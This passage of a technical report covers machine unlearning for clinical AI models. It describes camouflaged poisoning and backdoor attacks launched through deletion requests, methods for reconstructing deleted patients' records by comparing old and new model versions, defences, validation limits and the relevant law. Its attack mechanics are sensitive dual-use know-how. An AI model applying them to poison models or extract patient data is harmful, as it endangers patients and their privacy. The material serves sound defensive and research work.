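A single patient controls few records. The public Stanford collection contains about 3.4 chest X-rays per patient. At that rate, deleting the 900 camouflage images in the worked case would require requests from about 260 patients, and deleting 250 images would require about 70. Deleting the ten images in the smallest damaging requests would require three patients. But patients do not normally take or label their own X-rays, so they can't prepare the images in advance.

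Patients have more control over text data. In the AI scribe scenario from Abtahi and colleagues, several hundred recruited people supply false medical histories. Some of them could supply camouflage data, and each could later make a valid request to delete it.

A partner hospital is a more likely route for an attack, because it can withdraw thousands of records at once for an ordinary reason such as a change of policy. An insider who handles deletion requests could also file them in patients' names if nobody checks with the patients. Marchant and colleagues suggest that attackers could create fake user accounts, but this is harder in a hospital, where each record usually begins with a visit.

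An attack's effect also depends on when the developer processes deletion requests. If the developer updates the model immediately after each request, the attacker can choose when a backdoor appears and measure the effect of each deletion. Processing a month's requests together reduces that control.

### Honouring valid requests safely

Screening can conflict with patients' rights. The GDPR requires organisations to erase personal data "without undue delay" when a person validly requests it, and normally allows one month to respond. A hospital therefore can't put off a request just because many others arrived in the same week. Marchant and colleagues cite draft guidance from the UK regulator that erasure may require retraining or deleting a model.

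A developer rarely needs to refuse a deletion request. In camouflaged poisoning, the harmful records are the ones left after the deletion, so the developer can delete what the requester asked for and then investigate the remaining records from the same source.

In a **proof-of-ownership check**, the hospital confirms the requester's identity and matches the request to a stored record. This blocks altered images and requests filed in someone else's name. It does not stop the attack by Zhao and colleagues, which deletes only records that the attacker supplied. The hospital should ask for only the personal information it needs, or it will discourage genuine patients.

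**Grouping by source.** If 900 requests concern marked images from one hospital, the developer can set aside that hospital's other 9,100 images and retrain on the remaining 190,000. This removes the 300 poisoned images along with the camouflage, but it also leaves out 8,800 sound images until a radiologist has reviewed them. An attacker can make the pattern harder to see by spreading requests from 260 patients over two years, or about 11 a month.

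Before releasing the new model, the developer should compare it with the old one on a fixed set of X-rays, separately for each disease and hospital. This would catch most deletion requests that damage the model, but it would miss a backdoor unless the test images contained the trigger.

The deleted images may contain the trigger mark, in which case the developer can test the updated model on them. In the worked case, the 900 camouflage images all show diseased lungs with the mark. A model retrained without any poison should still find disease in most of them, while the backdoored model would call most of them "no finding". After retraining, a sudden failure on correctly labelled images that the developer has just removed is therefore a warning. This does not apply after gradient ascent, which causes such failures by design. The test would not catch the attack by Di and colleagues, which affects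 a single image. It also uses patients' images again after they have asked for their removal, so the hospital would need a legal basis for the test and would have to erase the images promptly afterwards.

**Rate limits.** The developer can limit how often the model changes by retraining on a fixed schedule, while the hospital removes each record from its training archive as soon as it has verified the request and finished any test. Capping the number of deletions per week would also slow an attacker, but it would make patients wait because of other people's requests. With a one-month deadline, the retraining interval has to be shorter than a month, since a request that arrives just after one update must wait for the next, and the new model needs testing before release. Under a two-week schedule, an attacker would gain nothing from a slowdown attack, because the developer retrains every two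 weeks anyway.

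## Limiting what a deletion reveals about the deleted patient

When a developer honours a deletion request, two versions of the model exist, one trained with the patient's record and one without it. Anyone who has both can compare them, and the difference may reveal more about the patient than either version alone. Simple averages have the same weakness. Suppose a ward reports that its 20 patients have an average age of 60 and then, after one patient withdraws, that the other 19 have an average age of 59. Together, the two averages show that the patient who withdrew is 20 × 60 − 19 × 59 = 79, although neither average alone gives anyone's age.

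### Recovering a record from a linear model

Linear regression predicts a number, such as a patient's length of stay, from a weighted sum of inputs. The weights w* with the smallest squared error satisfy

C · w* = y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the list of inputs for patient i and yᵢ is that patient's outcome. C is a table that adds up the products of every pair of inputs over all patients, plus a term for any penalty on large weights. Deleting a patient with inputs x and outcome y takes that patient's terms out of both sides, so the new weights w⁻ satisfy

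(C − x · xᵀ) · w⁻ = y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₙxₙ − y · x

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

C · (w* − w⁻) = (y − x · w⁻) · x

The bracket on the right is a single number, the new model's error for the deleted patient, so the change in the weights, multiplied by C, is proportional to the patient's inputs. An attacker doesn't know C but can estimate it from similar patients' data. Most models also have a constant input that is 1 for everyone, which lets the attacker scale the result correctly.

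A hypothetical model is trained on 1,000 patients, with age and kidney function as inputs. The two inputs are uncorrelated and measured in standard deviations from the average, so multiplying any change by C is the same as multiplying it by 1,000.

| Input | Change in weight | Change divided by the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0040 | 1 |
| Age | 0.0100 | 2.5 |
| Kidney function | −0.0048 | −1.2 |

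The last column is the deleted patient's record. An attacker who knows there were 1,000 patients can also work out the patient's outcome. Multiplying 0.004 by 1,000 gives 4, so the patient stayed four days longer than the new model predicts.

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, tested this on US census data from three states. They used one part of each dataset to train the model and the other as the attacker's public data. They then deleted one record at a time, fully retrained the model and tried to reconstruct the deleted record. For linear regression, the reconstructions were almost perfect, although a likelihood-ratio attack on similar models without a deletion did little better than guessing. For logistic regression, the formula is only approximate, but many reconstructions were still very similar to the deleted records.

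The attack also works on a linear layer trained on top of a fixed network, if the attacker knows that network. It first recovers the record's representation, then searches for an input that would produce it. Bertran and colleagues recovered recognisable photographs this way, but they used random mathematical features instead of a deep network, and their models classified at most about half of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Developers who train only a final layer to make certified removal possible should still take the risk seriously, because the certificate covers how the new model compares with a retrained one, not how it compares with the old one. The Newton step that Guo and colleagues use changes the weights by H⁻¹ · Δ, which an attacker can recover exactly by subtracting one version from the other.

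### Recognising a deletion from the model's answers

An attacker who can only query a model may still be able to tell whether a known person's record was deleted. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) simulated an attacker who submits the record to the model before and after the deletion and compares the probabilities returned. The attacker first trains similar models, deletes records from them and uses their outputs to train a classifier that recognises when a record has been deleted. The researchers trained each target model on 5,000 records, then retrained it after deleting one.

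| Model and data | Accuracy gap between training and new records | AUROC, old model only | AUROC, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Insta-NY (tabular) | 6.9 points | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Decision tree, Adult (income records) | 1.9 points | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 0.3 points | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 38.3 points | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 46.5 points | 0.630 | 0.881 |

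An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The logistic regression result matters because hospitals often use logistic regression for risk models and might assume that such a simple model leaks little.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack is relatively independent of overfitting, which holds for their simple models but not for their six neural networks. The attack scored at most 0.513 on the three networks with an accuracy gap below three points, and between 0.62 and 0.88 on the three with gaps of 25 to 47 points. A well-trained deep network therefore seems much less vulnerable to this attack, at least on average.

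### Deep networks and medical text

*Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attack by a company that hosts a developer's model and so receives the parameters of every version. The company treats the difference between two versions' parameters as an estimate of the deleted image's gradient, then searches for an image whose gradient points in the same direction.

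This recovered recognisable photographs after an approximate update that adds the deleted image's gradient back to the parameters. After full retraining, the recovered photographs were recognisable only when the training set had 16 images or fewer. Retraining involves new random choices, which also change the parameters and obscure the effect of one image. When the researchers deleted 128 images together, they could recognise only a few of the recovered images. They also show recovered chest X-rays, but do not report a measure of their quality or say whether they had retrained the model.

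Users without access to the model's parameters could sometimes work out which class the deleted images belonged to. In a medical model, that class could be a diagnosis. The researchers trained a model on 512 photographs in ten classes and deleted images from one class at a time. After full retraining, the attack identified the correct class in nine of ten tests when all of the roughly 50 images in that class had been deleted, but in only three of ten when five had been deleted. With the approximate update, it was correct in nine of ten tests even when only five images had been deleted.

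Language models can leak deleted text even after retraining. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned a language model on 1,000 synthetic patient notes, then fine-tuned it again from the same starting point without 100 of them. To reconstruct a deleted note, their attack chooses each token by the score

ln p(new) + s · [ln p(old) − ln p(new)]

where p(old) and p(new) are the probabilities from the two versions and s is greater than 1. This favours words that became less likely after the deletion. Suppose the old model gives "asthma" 40% and "psoriasis" 30%, and the new model gives them 45% and 10%. Both models prefer "asthma". With s = 2, the score is the logarithm of p(old)²/p(new), which is 0.36 for "asthma" and 0.9 for "psoriasis", so the attack chooses "psoriasis".

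The simulated attacker already knew details such as the patient's name and date of birth. The table shows how often the attack reproduced the rest of a deleted text exactly.

| Deleted text | New model only | Old model only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patient notes | 0% | 14% | 21% |
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles, Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |

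Two-thirds of the exposed patient notes could already be recovered from the old model alone, so an old copy is dangerous even if an attacker can't compare it with the new model. Comparing the two exposes more notes. The medical model was also trained for 11 passes through its notes, compared with two or three in the other tests, which probably increased memorisation.

In a further test, Wu and colleagues found that approximate unlearning leaked less than retraining, whereas Hu and colleagues found the opposite for images. This is probably because the methods tested on text damaged the model, which made the comparison less informative.

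### Patients who stay in the training data

A deletion can also weaken the privacy of patients who did not ask for one. Suppose three patients in a training set have a rare condition and two withdraw their records. The model can then learn about the condition only from the third patient, whose record may become easier to identify.

In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) measured how removing the most exposed images from CIFAR-10 affected the rest. They used 200,000 models to find the 5,000 most exposed of 50,000 images, then repeated the likelihood-ratio attack on models trained without them. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the attack identified 0.6% of the remaining images, compared with the 0.1% expected if the removal had not affected them. Images that had looked ordinary beside the extreme ones had apparently become outliers. Removing 5,000 images at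 random had no such effect.

Withdrawals by the most exposed patients are more worrying than random withdrawals. Carlini and colleagues point out that people who learn from a privacy audit that they are at risk may be the most likely to withdraw. A developer should repeat the audit after removing such a group, because the old scores no longer apply.

Evidence that ordinary deletions expose the remaining patients is weaker. When Chen and colleagues deleted one record, attacks on the others reached an AUROC below 0.6. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) report that a standard membership attack correctly labelled 80.3% of the retained CIFAR-10 images as members before retraining and 90.9% afterwards. The rate rose by 7 to 11 percentage points on three other image collections. They give no false positive rate for this comparison, so the attack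 may have become more likely to label any image a member, whether or not it was one.

### Who might hold both versions

When a model's weights are public, anyone who downloaded the old version can keep it and compare it with the version the developer publishes after a deletion.

A vendor may offer several versions of a model at once so that hospitals can switch when they are ready. Even if it offers only the latest, a user can save the probabilities returned by the old version and later repeat the same queries on the new one.

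Old versions also remain in the developer's archive for rollback and as evidence after an attack, so an intruder or insider could obtain both the old and new versions. In federated learning, every partner receives the shared model repeatedly during training. If one of 20 hospitals removes a patient's record, the other 19 may hold the model's parameters from before and after the removal. They can also estimate C from their own records of similar patients.

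The risk is much lower when clinicians see only the model's finding and nobody outside the developer can obtain the model's parameters. An attacker also has to know roughly what changed, which is harder if an update includes other deletions and new data.

### Protecting a release after a deletion

Deleting several records together mixes their effects. In linear regression, an attacker recovers the sum of the deleted patients' inputs, each multiplied by the new model's error for that patient. Suppose a second patient, with inputs of 1, −0.5 and 0.4 and an error of two days, is deleted from the invented model along with the first. The attacker would reconstruct an age of 1.5 and a kidney function of −0.67, which match neither patient. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, deleting 10 of 5,000 records together lowered the attack's AUROC for logistic regression from 0.97 to 0.84, so batching helped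 but left most of the risk. Batching does not reduce the model's accuracy, but patients wait longer for deletion, and the law limits that wait.

Restricting access to old versions of the model prevents attackers from comparing them with the new one. The developer can shut down the old interface, ask partners to delete their copies and keep one archived copy offline with logged access. This makes rollback slower, and the developer cannot recall public weights or verify that partners have deleted their copies.

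Returning labels without probabilities reduced the AUROC in the same tests from 0.97 to 0.55, while returning only the highest probability reduced it to just 0.95. With labels alone, clinicians would lose information that they may need to judge a borderline case, and the patient would still not be protected from someone who has the model's parameters. Chen and colleagues also warn that an attacker may be able to estimate the hidden probabilities through repeated queries.

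Differential privacy with a privacy budget of ε = 4.64 lowered the AUROC to 0.52. If the developer retrains from scratch, the new model does not depend on the deleted record, so the old model's guarantee also limits what comparing the two versions can reveal about that patient. Patients who stay are in both versions, however, and in the simplest accounting the privacy budgets of the versions add up for them. At ε = 1 per version, seven releases raise the limit on the true positive rate from 2.7 to about 1,100 times the false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, that limit exceeds 100% and so rules nothing out. A developer who retrains every two weeks would reach that point in about three months. Avoiding it would require a smaller ε for each version, which would reduce accuracy further.

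Adding noise without a formal privacy guarantee has given mixed results. Hu and colleagues could blur the recovered photographs, but the model lost about 7% of its accuracy. Wu and colleagues, working with news articles, had to add so much noise that the model did little better on the retained text than before fine-tuning.

Training the new version on extra data was also less useful for text than for images. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned their updated model on 100 more photographs, which blurred the recovered images and raised accuracy by 17%. When Wu and colleagues added ten times as much unrelated text as they had deleted, the attack became only slightly less effective. Fu and colleagues compared three defences, which were returning only labels, differential privacy and dropout. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, offered the best balance between privacy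 and accuracy.

Sharding can also help, because averaging several models dilutes the effect of one record. But if each hospital has its own shard, an attacker who has the parameters can see which model changed and learn which hospital the patient attended.

### Removing poisoned records

Removing synthetic poison, such as the false medical articles in the experiments by Alber and colleagues, exposes no patient because the data doesn't describe real people. The 300 poisoned images in the worked case, however, are real patients' X-rays, so removing them requires the same protection as any other deletion.

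A deletion could also reveal the trigger. If the developer removed the 240 known images with an approximate update, the different lungs in those images would tend to blur into an average, while the mark they share would add up. Someone who compared the old and new models might therefore recover the mark more easily than any patient's image, and could use it against a hospital that still runs the old model. None of these studies tested this on a backdoor.

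The developer in the worked case instead retrains without the affected hospital's data, so the first repaired version's training set differs from the original's by 10,000 images. Once a radiologist has checked the data, the developer may restore the 9,700 sound images in a later version. That version's training set would differ from the original's by only the 300 poisoned images, so comparing the two models would reveal more about those images. The randomness of retraining will probably still hide individual X-rays in a deep network, but the developer should retire every copy of the original model before releasing the later version.

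## Returning a corrected model to clinical use

The developer in the worked case now has a model trained on 190,000 X-rays from 19 hospitals, and the mark no longer makes it miss disease. Before hospitals use it again, someone has to decide whether it is good enough for patients, including those at the hospital whose images the developer left out.

### Eight steps from report to release

Porter and colleagues propose eight steps, based on expert judgement, for removing data from a clinical model. The clearest examples they cite of unlearning in practice come from image generators and research on shared medical imaging models. The table shows their steps applied to the worked case.

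| Step | Worked case |
|---|---|
| Intake | A radiologist reports that the model missed disease on marked X-rays. The hospital logs the report and confirms who can order a repair. |
| Impact mapping | The developer lists every version that trained on the affected hospital's images and every hospital that runs one. |
| Containment | The hospitals stop using the model or return to a version that finds disease when the mark is present. |
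| Approval | A safety committee sets the limits that the new model must meet and the time that hospitals can manage without it. |
| Method choice | The developer chooses retraining without the affected hospital's data and records the reason. |
| Execution | The developer freezes a copy of the old model for comparison, retrains separately and logs which records it left out. |
| Validation | The developer runs the agreed tests. If the model fails, the developer rolls back or refers the decision upwards. |
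| Deployment | The developer updates its register of models, tells clinicians what changed and monitors the results. |

Impact mapping has to cover training labels as well as copies of the model. If the labels come from radiologists' reports, a radiologist who accepted a false "no finding" has also created a false label for the next training set. The hospitals should reread the X-rays that the poisoned model cleared, starting with the marked ones. Rereading will also find patients whose disease went untreated and who need care regardless of how well the model is repaired.

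The committee should set its limits before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, if the new model detected 6% less disease at one hospital, everyone waiting for it would have a reason to call that drop acceptable.

### What a repair can damage

Removing data can make a model worse for patients who resemble the people in that data. Porter and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a skin model that unlearns melanoma cases from one group and then does worse on other patients with similar skin.

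*Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images* (Nahass, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured such effects on 1,000 photographs of the retina, each from a different patient and showing diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma or another retinal disorder. The researchers tried to remove the influence of one type of camera, as a hospital might after a recall.

Their method starts with the calculation that an attacker uses to make an adversarial example. For each photograph in the forget set, the program searches for a small change δ that makes the original model give a different answer:

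δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + (c/t) · sign(g + γ · z)

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, z is random noise, γ sets its strength, and c/t is a step size that shrinks over time. The program then gives the unaltered photograph the new, wrong label and fine-tunes the model on it. The table shows accuracy on photographs that no model had trained on.

| Model | New photographs from the removed camera | Other new photographs |
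|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 55% | 71% |
| Continued training on the retain set | 81% | 65% |
| SCRUB | 82% | 70% |
| New method | 10% | 51% |

Random guessing among three diagnoses would be right about a third of the time. The model was right only 10% of the time for patients photographed with that camera, so it had learned to avoid the correct diagnosis for them. It also became much less accurate for everyone else.

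Full retraining probably reduced accuracy for the camera's patients too. The study gives no figure for the original model, but the methods that changed it least scored between 79% and 86% on these photographs. Retraining does not always reduce accuracy in this way, as the *Lethe* results on polyps and skin lesions showed, so the developer in the worked case has to test for it at the affected hospital.

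Nahass and colleagues designed their method to cause misclassification, because they wanted outdated data to stop influencing predictions. They warn that if a patient asks a hospital to delete their data, a model corrected this way could misclassify that patient's later images. They suggest keeping a register of the patients and groups whose data a model has unlearned, so that clinicians do not rely on the model for them. However, the register would hold information about people who had asked for their data to be deleted. Retraining without the patient's record avoids the misclassification problem, because it teaches the model nothing false about that record.

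Forced misclassification is also risky after a search for poison. If a method gave a different label to every image flagged by the hypothetical detector described earlier, it would put false labels on 1,997 clean images, more than six times as many as the attacker planted.

A repair can also make a model easier to mislead without changing its answers on ordinary images. In the linear classifier described earlier, a patient with pneumonia scored 2, and an attacker could lower that score to 0 by changing every pixel by one brightness level. If unlearning lowered the patient's score to 1, the model would still report disease, but the attacker could lower the score to 0 by changing every pixel by only half a level. The developer should therefore attack the old and new models with changes of the same size and compare the results.

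### Setting limits for the worked case

Porter and colleagues recommend testing how well the corrected model separates sick patients from healthy ones, whether its probabilities are accurate (calibration), how it performs in important subgroups and, where feasible, how well it resists membership inference. They suggest setting both a minimum score and a maximum drop from the old model's score. Without the minimum, a model allowed to drop two percentage points per update could drop 20 points over ten updates.

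Calibration needs a separate test because a model can rank patients perfectly and still give misleading probabilities. If an approximate repair lowers every patient's predicted log-odds of disease by 0.5, the ranking stays the same, but a patient whose predicted probability should be 50% gets 38%, which may fall below the level at which a clinician orders a scan.

To compare two models, the developer gives both the same n X-rays. If only the old model is right on b of them and only the new model is right on c, the new model's loss of accuracy is (b − c)/n. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about

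(b − c)/n + 1.96 · √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

The new model passes only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its loss in sensitivity is within the limit. Suppose that, of 2,000 X-rays with disease, the old model alone finds 60 cases and the new model alone finds 44. The loss is 0.8 percentage points, and the upper end of the interval is 1.8.

All limits and results in the next table are invented. A real committee would set limits based on the harm each kind of error causes.

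| Check | Test X-rays | Limit | Result | Worst plausible result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease found, all hospitals | 2,000 with disease | At least 85% | 89.2% | 87.8% | Pass |
| Loss compared with the old model | The same 2,000 | 2 points | 0.8 | 1.8 | Pass |
| Extra false alarms | 2,000 healthy | 2 points | 0.5 | 1.4 | Pass |
| Actual cases divided by predicted cases | 5,000 mixed | 0.9 to 1.1 | 1.03 | 1.07 | Pass |
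| Extra misses caused by the mark | 1,000 with disease, with and without the mark | 2 points | 0.8 | 1.7 | Pass |
| Loss on adversarially altered X-rays | 2,000 with disease | 3 points | 1.1 | 2.7 | Pass |
| Loss at the affected hospital | 400 with disease | 5 points | 6.0 | 9.3 | Fail |

The new model is ready for the 19 hospitals whose data it was trained on, provided that it also passes the test at each of them. Radiologists at the affected hospital should work without it until a later version, also trained on that hospital's 9,700 unpoisoned images, passes the same test there.

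The test X-rays must be new, because the poisoned model has an unfair advantage on images it trained on. Radiologists should also label them afresh. If the developer took 1,000 test images from the affected hospital's archive and trusted their labels, about 30 of those labels would be poisoned. The poisoned model would appear to be right on those images and the corrected model wrong, which could favour the poisoned model by up to three percentage points.

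Small groups are hard to test. With 100 X-rays instead of 400, and the same rate of disagreement between the two models, the corrected model would fail at the affected hospital even if both models found the same number of cases. Testing many groups also makes it more likely that a sound model will fail somewhere by chance. If it has a 10% chance of failing at each of 20 hospitals, it has an 88% chance of failing at one or more. The committee can agree in advance to repeat a failed test once, on a larger sample, but the limits would mean little if it repeated tests until the model passed.

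Porter and colleagues want clinicians to receive a note that explains what changed in the model, why, and how the change affected accuracy and calibration. After an attack, the note should not describe the trigger while any hospital still runs the old model.

### What the law requires

The developer must also check whether the law allows the corrected model back into use, and whether it requires anything more of the repair.

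The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists data poisoning among the attacks these systems need protection against. These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The law firm CMS places medical devices in the later group.

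A system already on the market by then must comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A developer who expects to retrain after August 2028 should take legal advice on whether removing a hospital's data counts as a significant change. The European Commission can also limit specific duties where product law already provides equivalent protection, so the final requirements for medical devices may differ from the current text.

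The GDPR's right to erasure already applies, but Porter and colleagues write that no court has tested whether it extends to a trained model's parameters. They report that in Opinion 28/2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, calls for assessing case by case whether a model still involves processing personal data. A hospital therefore cannot assume that deleting the original record is enough, or that every erasure request obliges it to retrain the model.

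The European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation on the use of health records, takes a narrower approach. According to Porter and colleagues, the opt-out in its Article 71 covers future uses of a person's data for purposes such as research, and does not require developers to remove that data from models they have already trained. Porter and colleagues say this is partly because one person's contribution is difficult to trace.

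In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets cybersecurity requirements for "cyber devices", broadly those that contain software and can connect to the internet. Blue Goat Cyber, a company that sells security services to device makers, says manufacturers must provide a list of software components and a plan for handling vulnerabilities after sale. The list can help trace a compromised software library, but it does not show which patient records were used to train a model.

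### What guidance adds

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues guidance that manufacturers do not have to follow. Its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) replaced a June 2025 version and, as the trade magazine 24x7 reports, covers the duties in section 524B. Mitra and colleagues note that a separate 2025 FDA draft on devices that use AI lists data poisoning as a risk.

The guidance most relevant to retraining concerns predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device before selling it. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan include the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The FDA describes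 the plans as optional.

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the changes must be specific, verifiable and within the device's intended use. The manufacturer should also state what would trigger retraining, which parts of the model may change, and how it will check that performance does not get worse in other respects.

The developer of the X-ray model could have written a plan to retrain the same network without data from any hospital whose records failed a check, and to release the retrained model only if it met agreed limits. It is best to write such a plan before the first version goes on sale, because without one the developer would have to work out whether the repair needs a new FDA application while hospitals wait.

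According to *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, the Health Sector Coordinating Council's cybersecurity group, a coalition of more than 400 organisations, also issued guidance in November 2025. The guidance names model poisoning, data corruption and adversarial attacks, and calls for dedicated plans to respond to them and for devices with security built in from the start. A US executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to help rural hospitals and other critical services obtain cybersecurity tools, but does not mention data poisoning.

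Porter and colleagues conclude that neither the AI Act nor the FDA's guidance on change control plans sets a concrete standard for showing that unlearning worked. They also say that privacy laws are vague about what counts as adequate erasure from an AI system, and that researchers have not agreed on a standard test. A developer can therefore document a careful repair but cannot show that it meets an official standard, so the committee's own limits, and its reasons for choosing them, matter more.

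### When a vendor hosts the model

Because a hospital cannot inspect a hosted model's parameters, it depends on what the vendor agrees to before the sale. Porter and colleagues' purchase requirements include terms on which method the vendor would use to remove data, how strong an assurance that method gives, how long removal would take, and when the vendor would restore an earlier version.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
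|---|---|---|
| Signed statement from the vendor | The vendor accepts responsibility for the removal | Whether the removal worked |
| Lists of the training data for both versions | The vendor retrained without the named records | Whether other records were poisoned |
| Tests by an outside auditor with access to the parameters | How the repaired model responds to known triggers | Whether it responds to unknown ones |
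| The hospital's own tests | How well the model works for local patients | What influence remains in the parameters |

Public documents are unlikely to supply the missing information. In the FDA summaries that Mitra and colleagues examined, some manufacturers assessed security with proprietary methods, which outsiders cannot easily judge. None of the summaries mentioned security assessment until 2014, though mentions have become more common since.

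The hospital can still protect itself by keeping a private set of a few hundred X-rays, some with the mark and some without, and running them through the model regularly. If the model's answers change without an announced update, the hospital should ask the vendor why. The hospital should not share these X-rays with the vendor, because a model trained on them could pass the test and still fail on new patients.

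### When to withdraw the model

Withdrawing a model can also harm patients. Suppose radiologists miss 40 of every 1,000 X-rays with disease when they use the model and 55 when they work alone. Withdrawing it would then lead to 15 more missed diagnoses per 1,000. Suppose also that the attacker's mark raises the chance that the radiologist misses the disease by 50 percentage points. Keeping the poisoned model would do equal harm only if 3% of the X-rays with disease carried the mark.

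This comparison favours keeping the model when the mark is rare, but the attacker decides how often the mark appears and on which patients' X-rays, so last month's rate is a poor guide to next month's. A hospital could keep using the model and have a radiologist read every marked X-ray without it, but only if the hospital knows what the mark looks like and can reliably detect faint or cropped copies. If the mark is unknown, suspending the model is safer.

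How disruptive it is to withdraw a model also depends on who would do the work instead. A large hospital can ask its radiologists to read every X-ray unaided for a few weeks. A clinic with no radiologist might have to send images elsewhere and wait days for an answer. It may be safer for that clinic to switch to an older version or a different supplier's model, after testing it on local patients.

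Permanent withdrawal is the better choice when the developer cannot produce a version that meets the limits, or when a vendor will not provide enough evidence for the hospital to judge a repair. Porter and colleagues write that deletion may then be the only defensible remedy. They add that approximate unlearning may be inadequate when a patient withdraws consent. If neither retraining nor certified removal is feasible, the developer may have to retire a model that works well.
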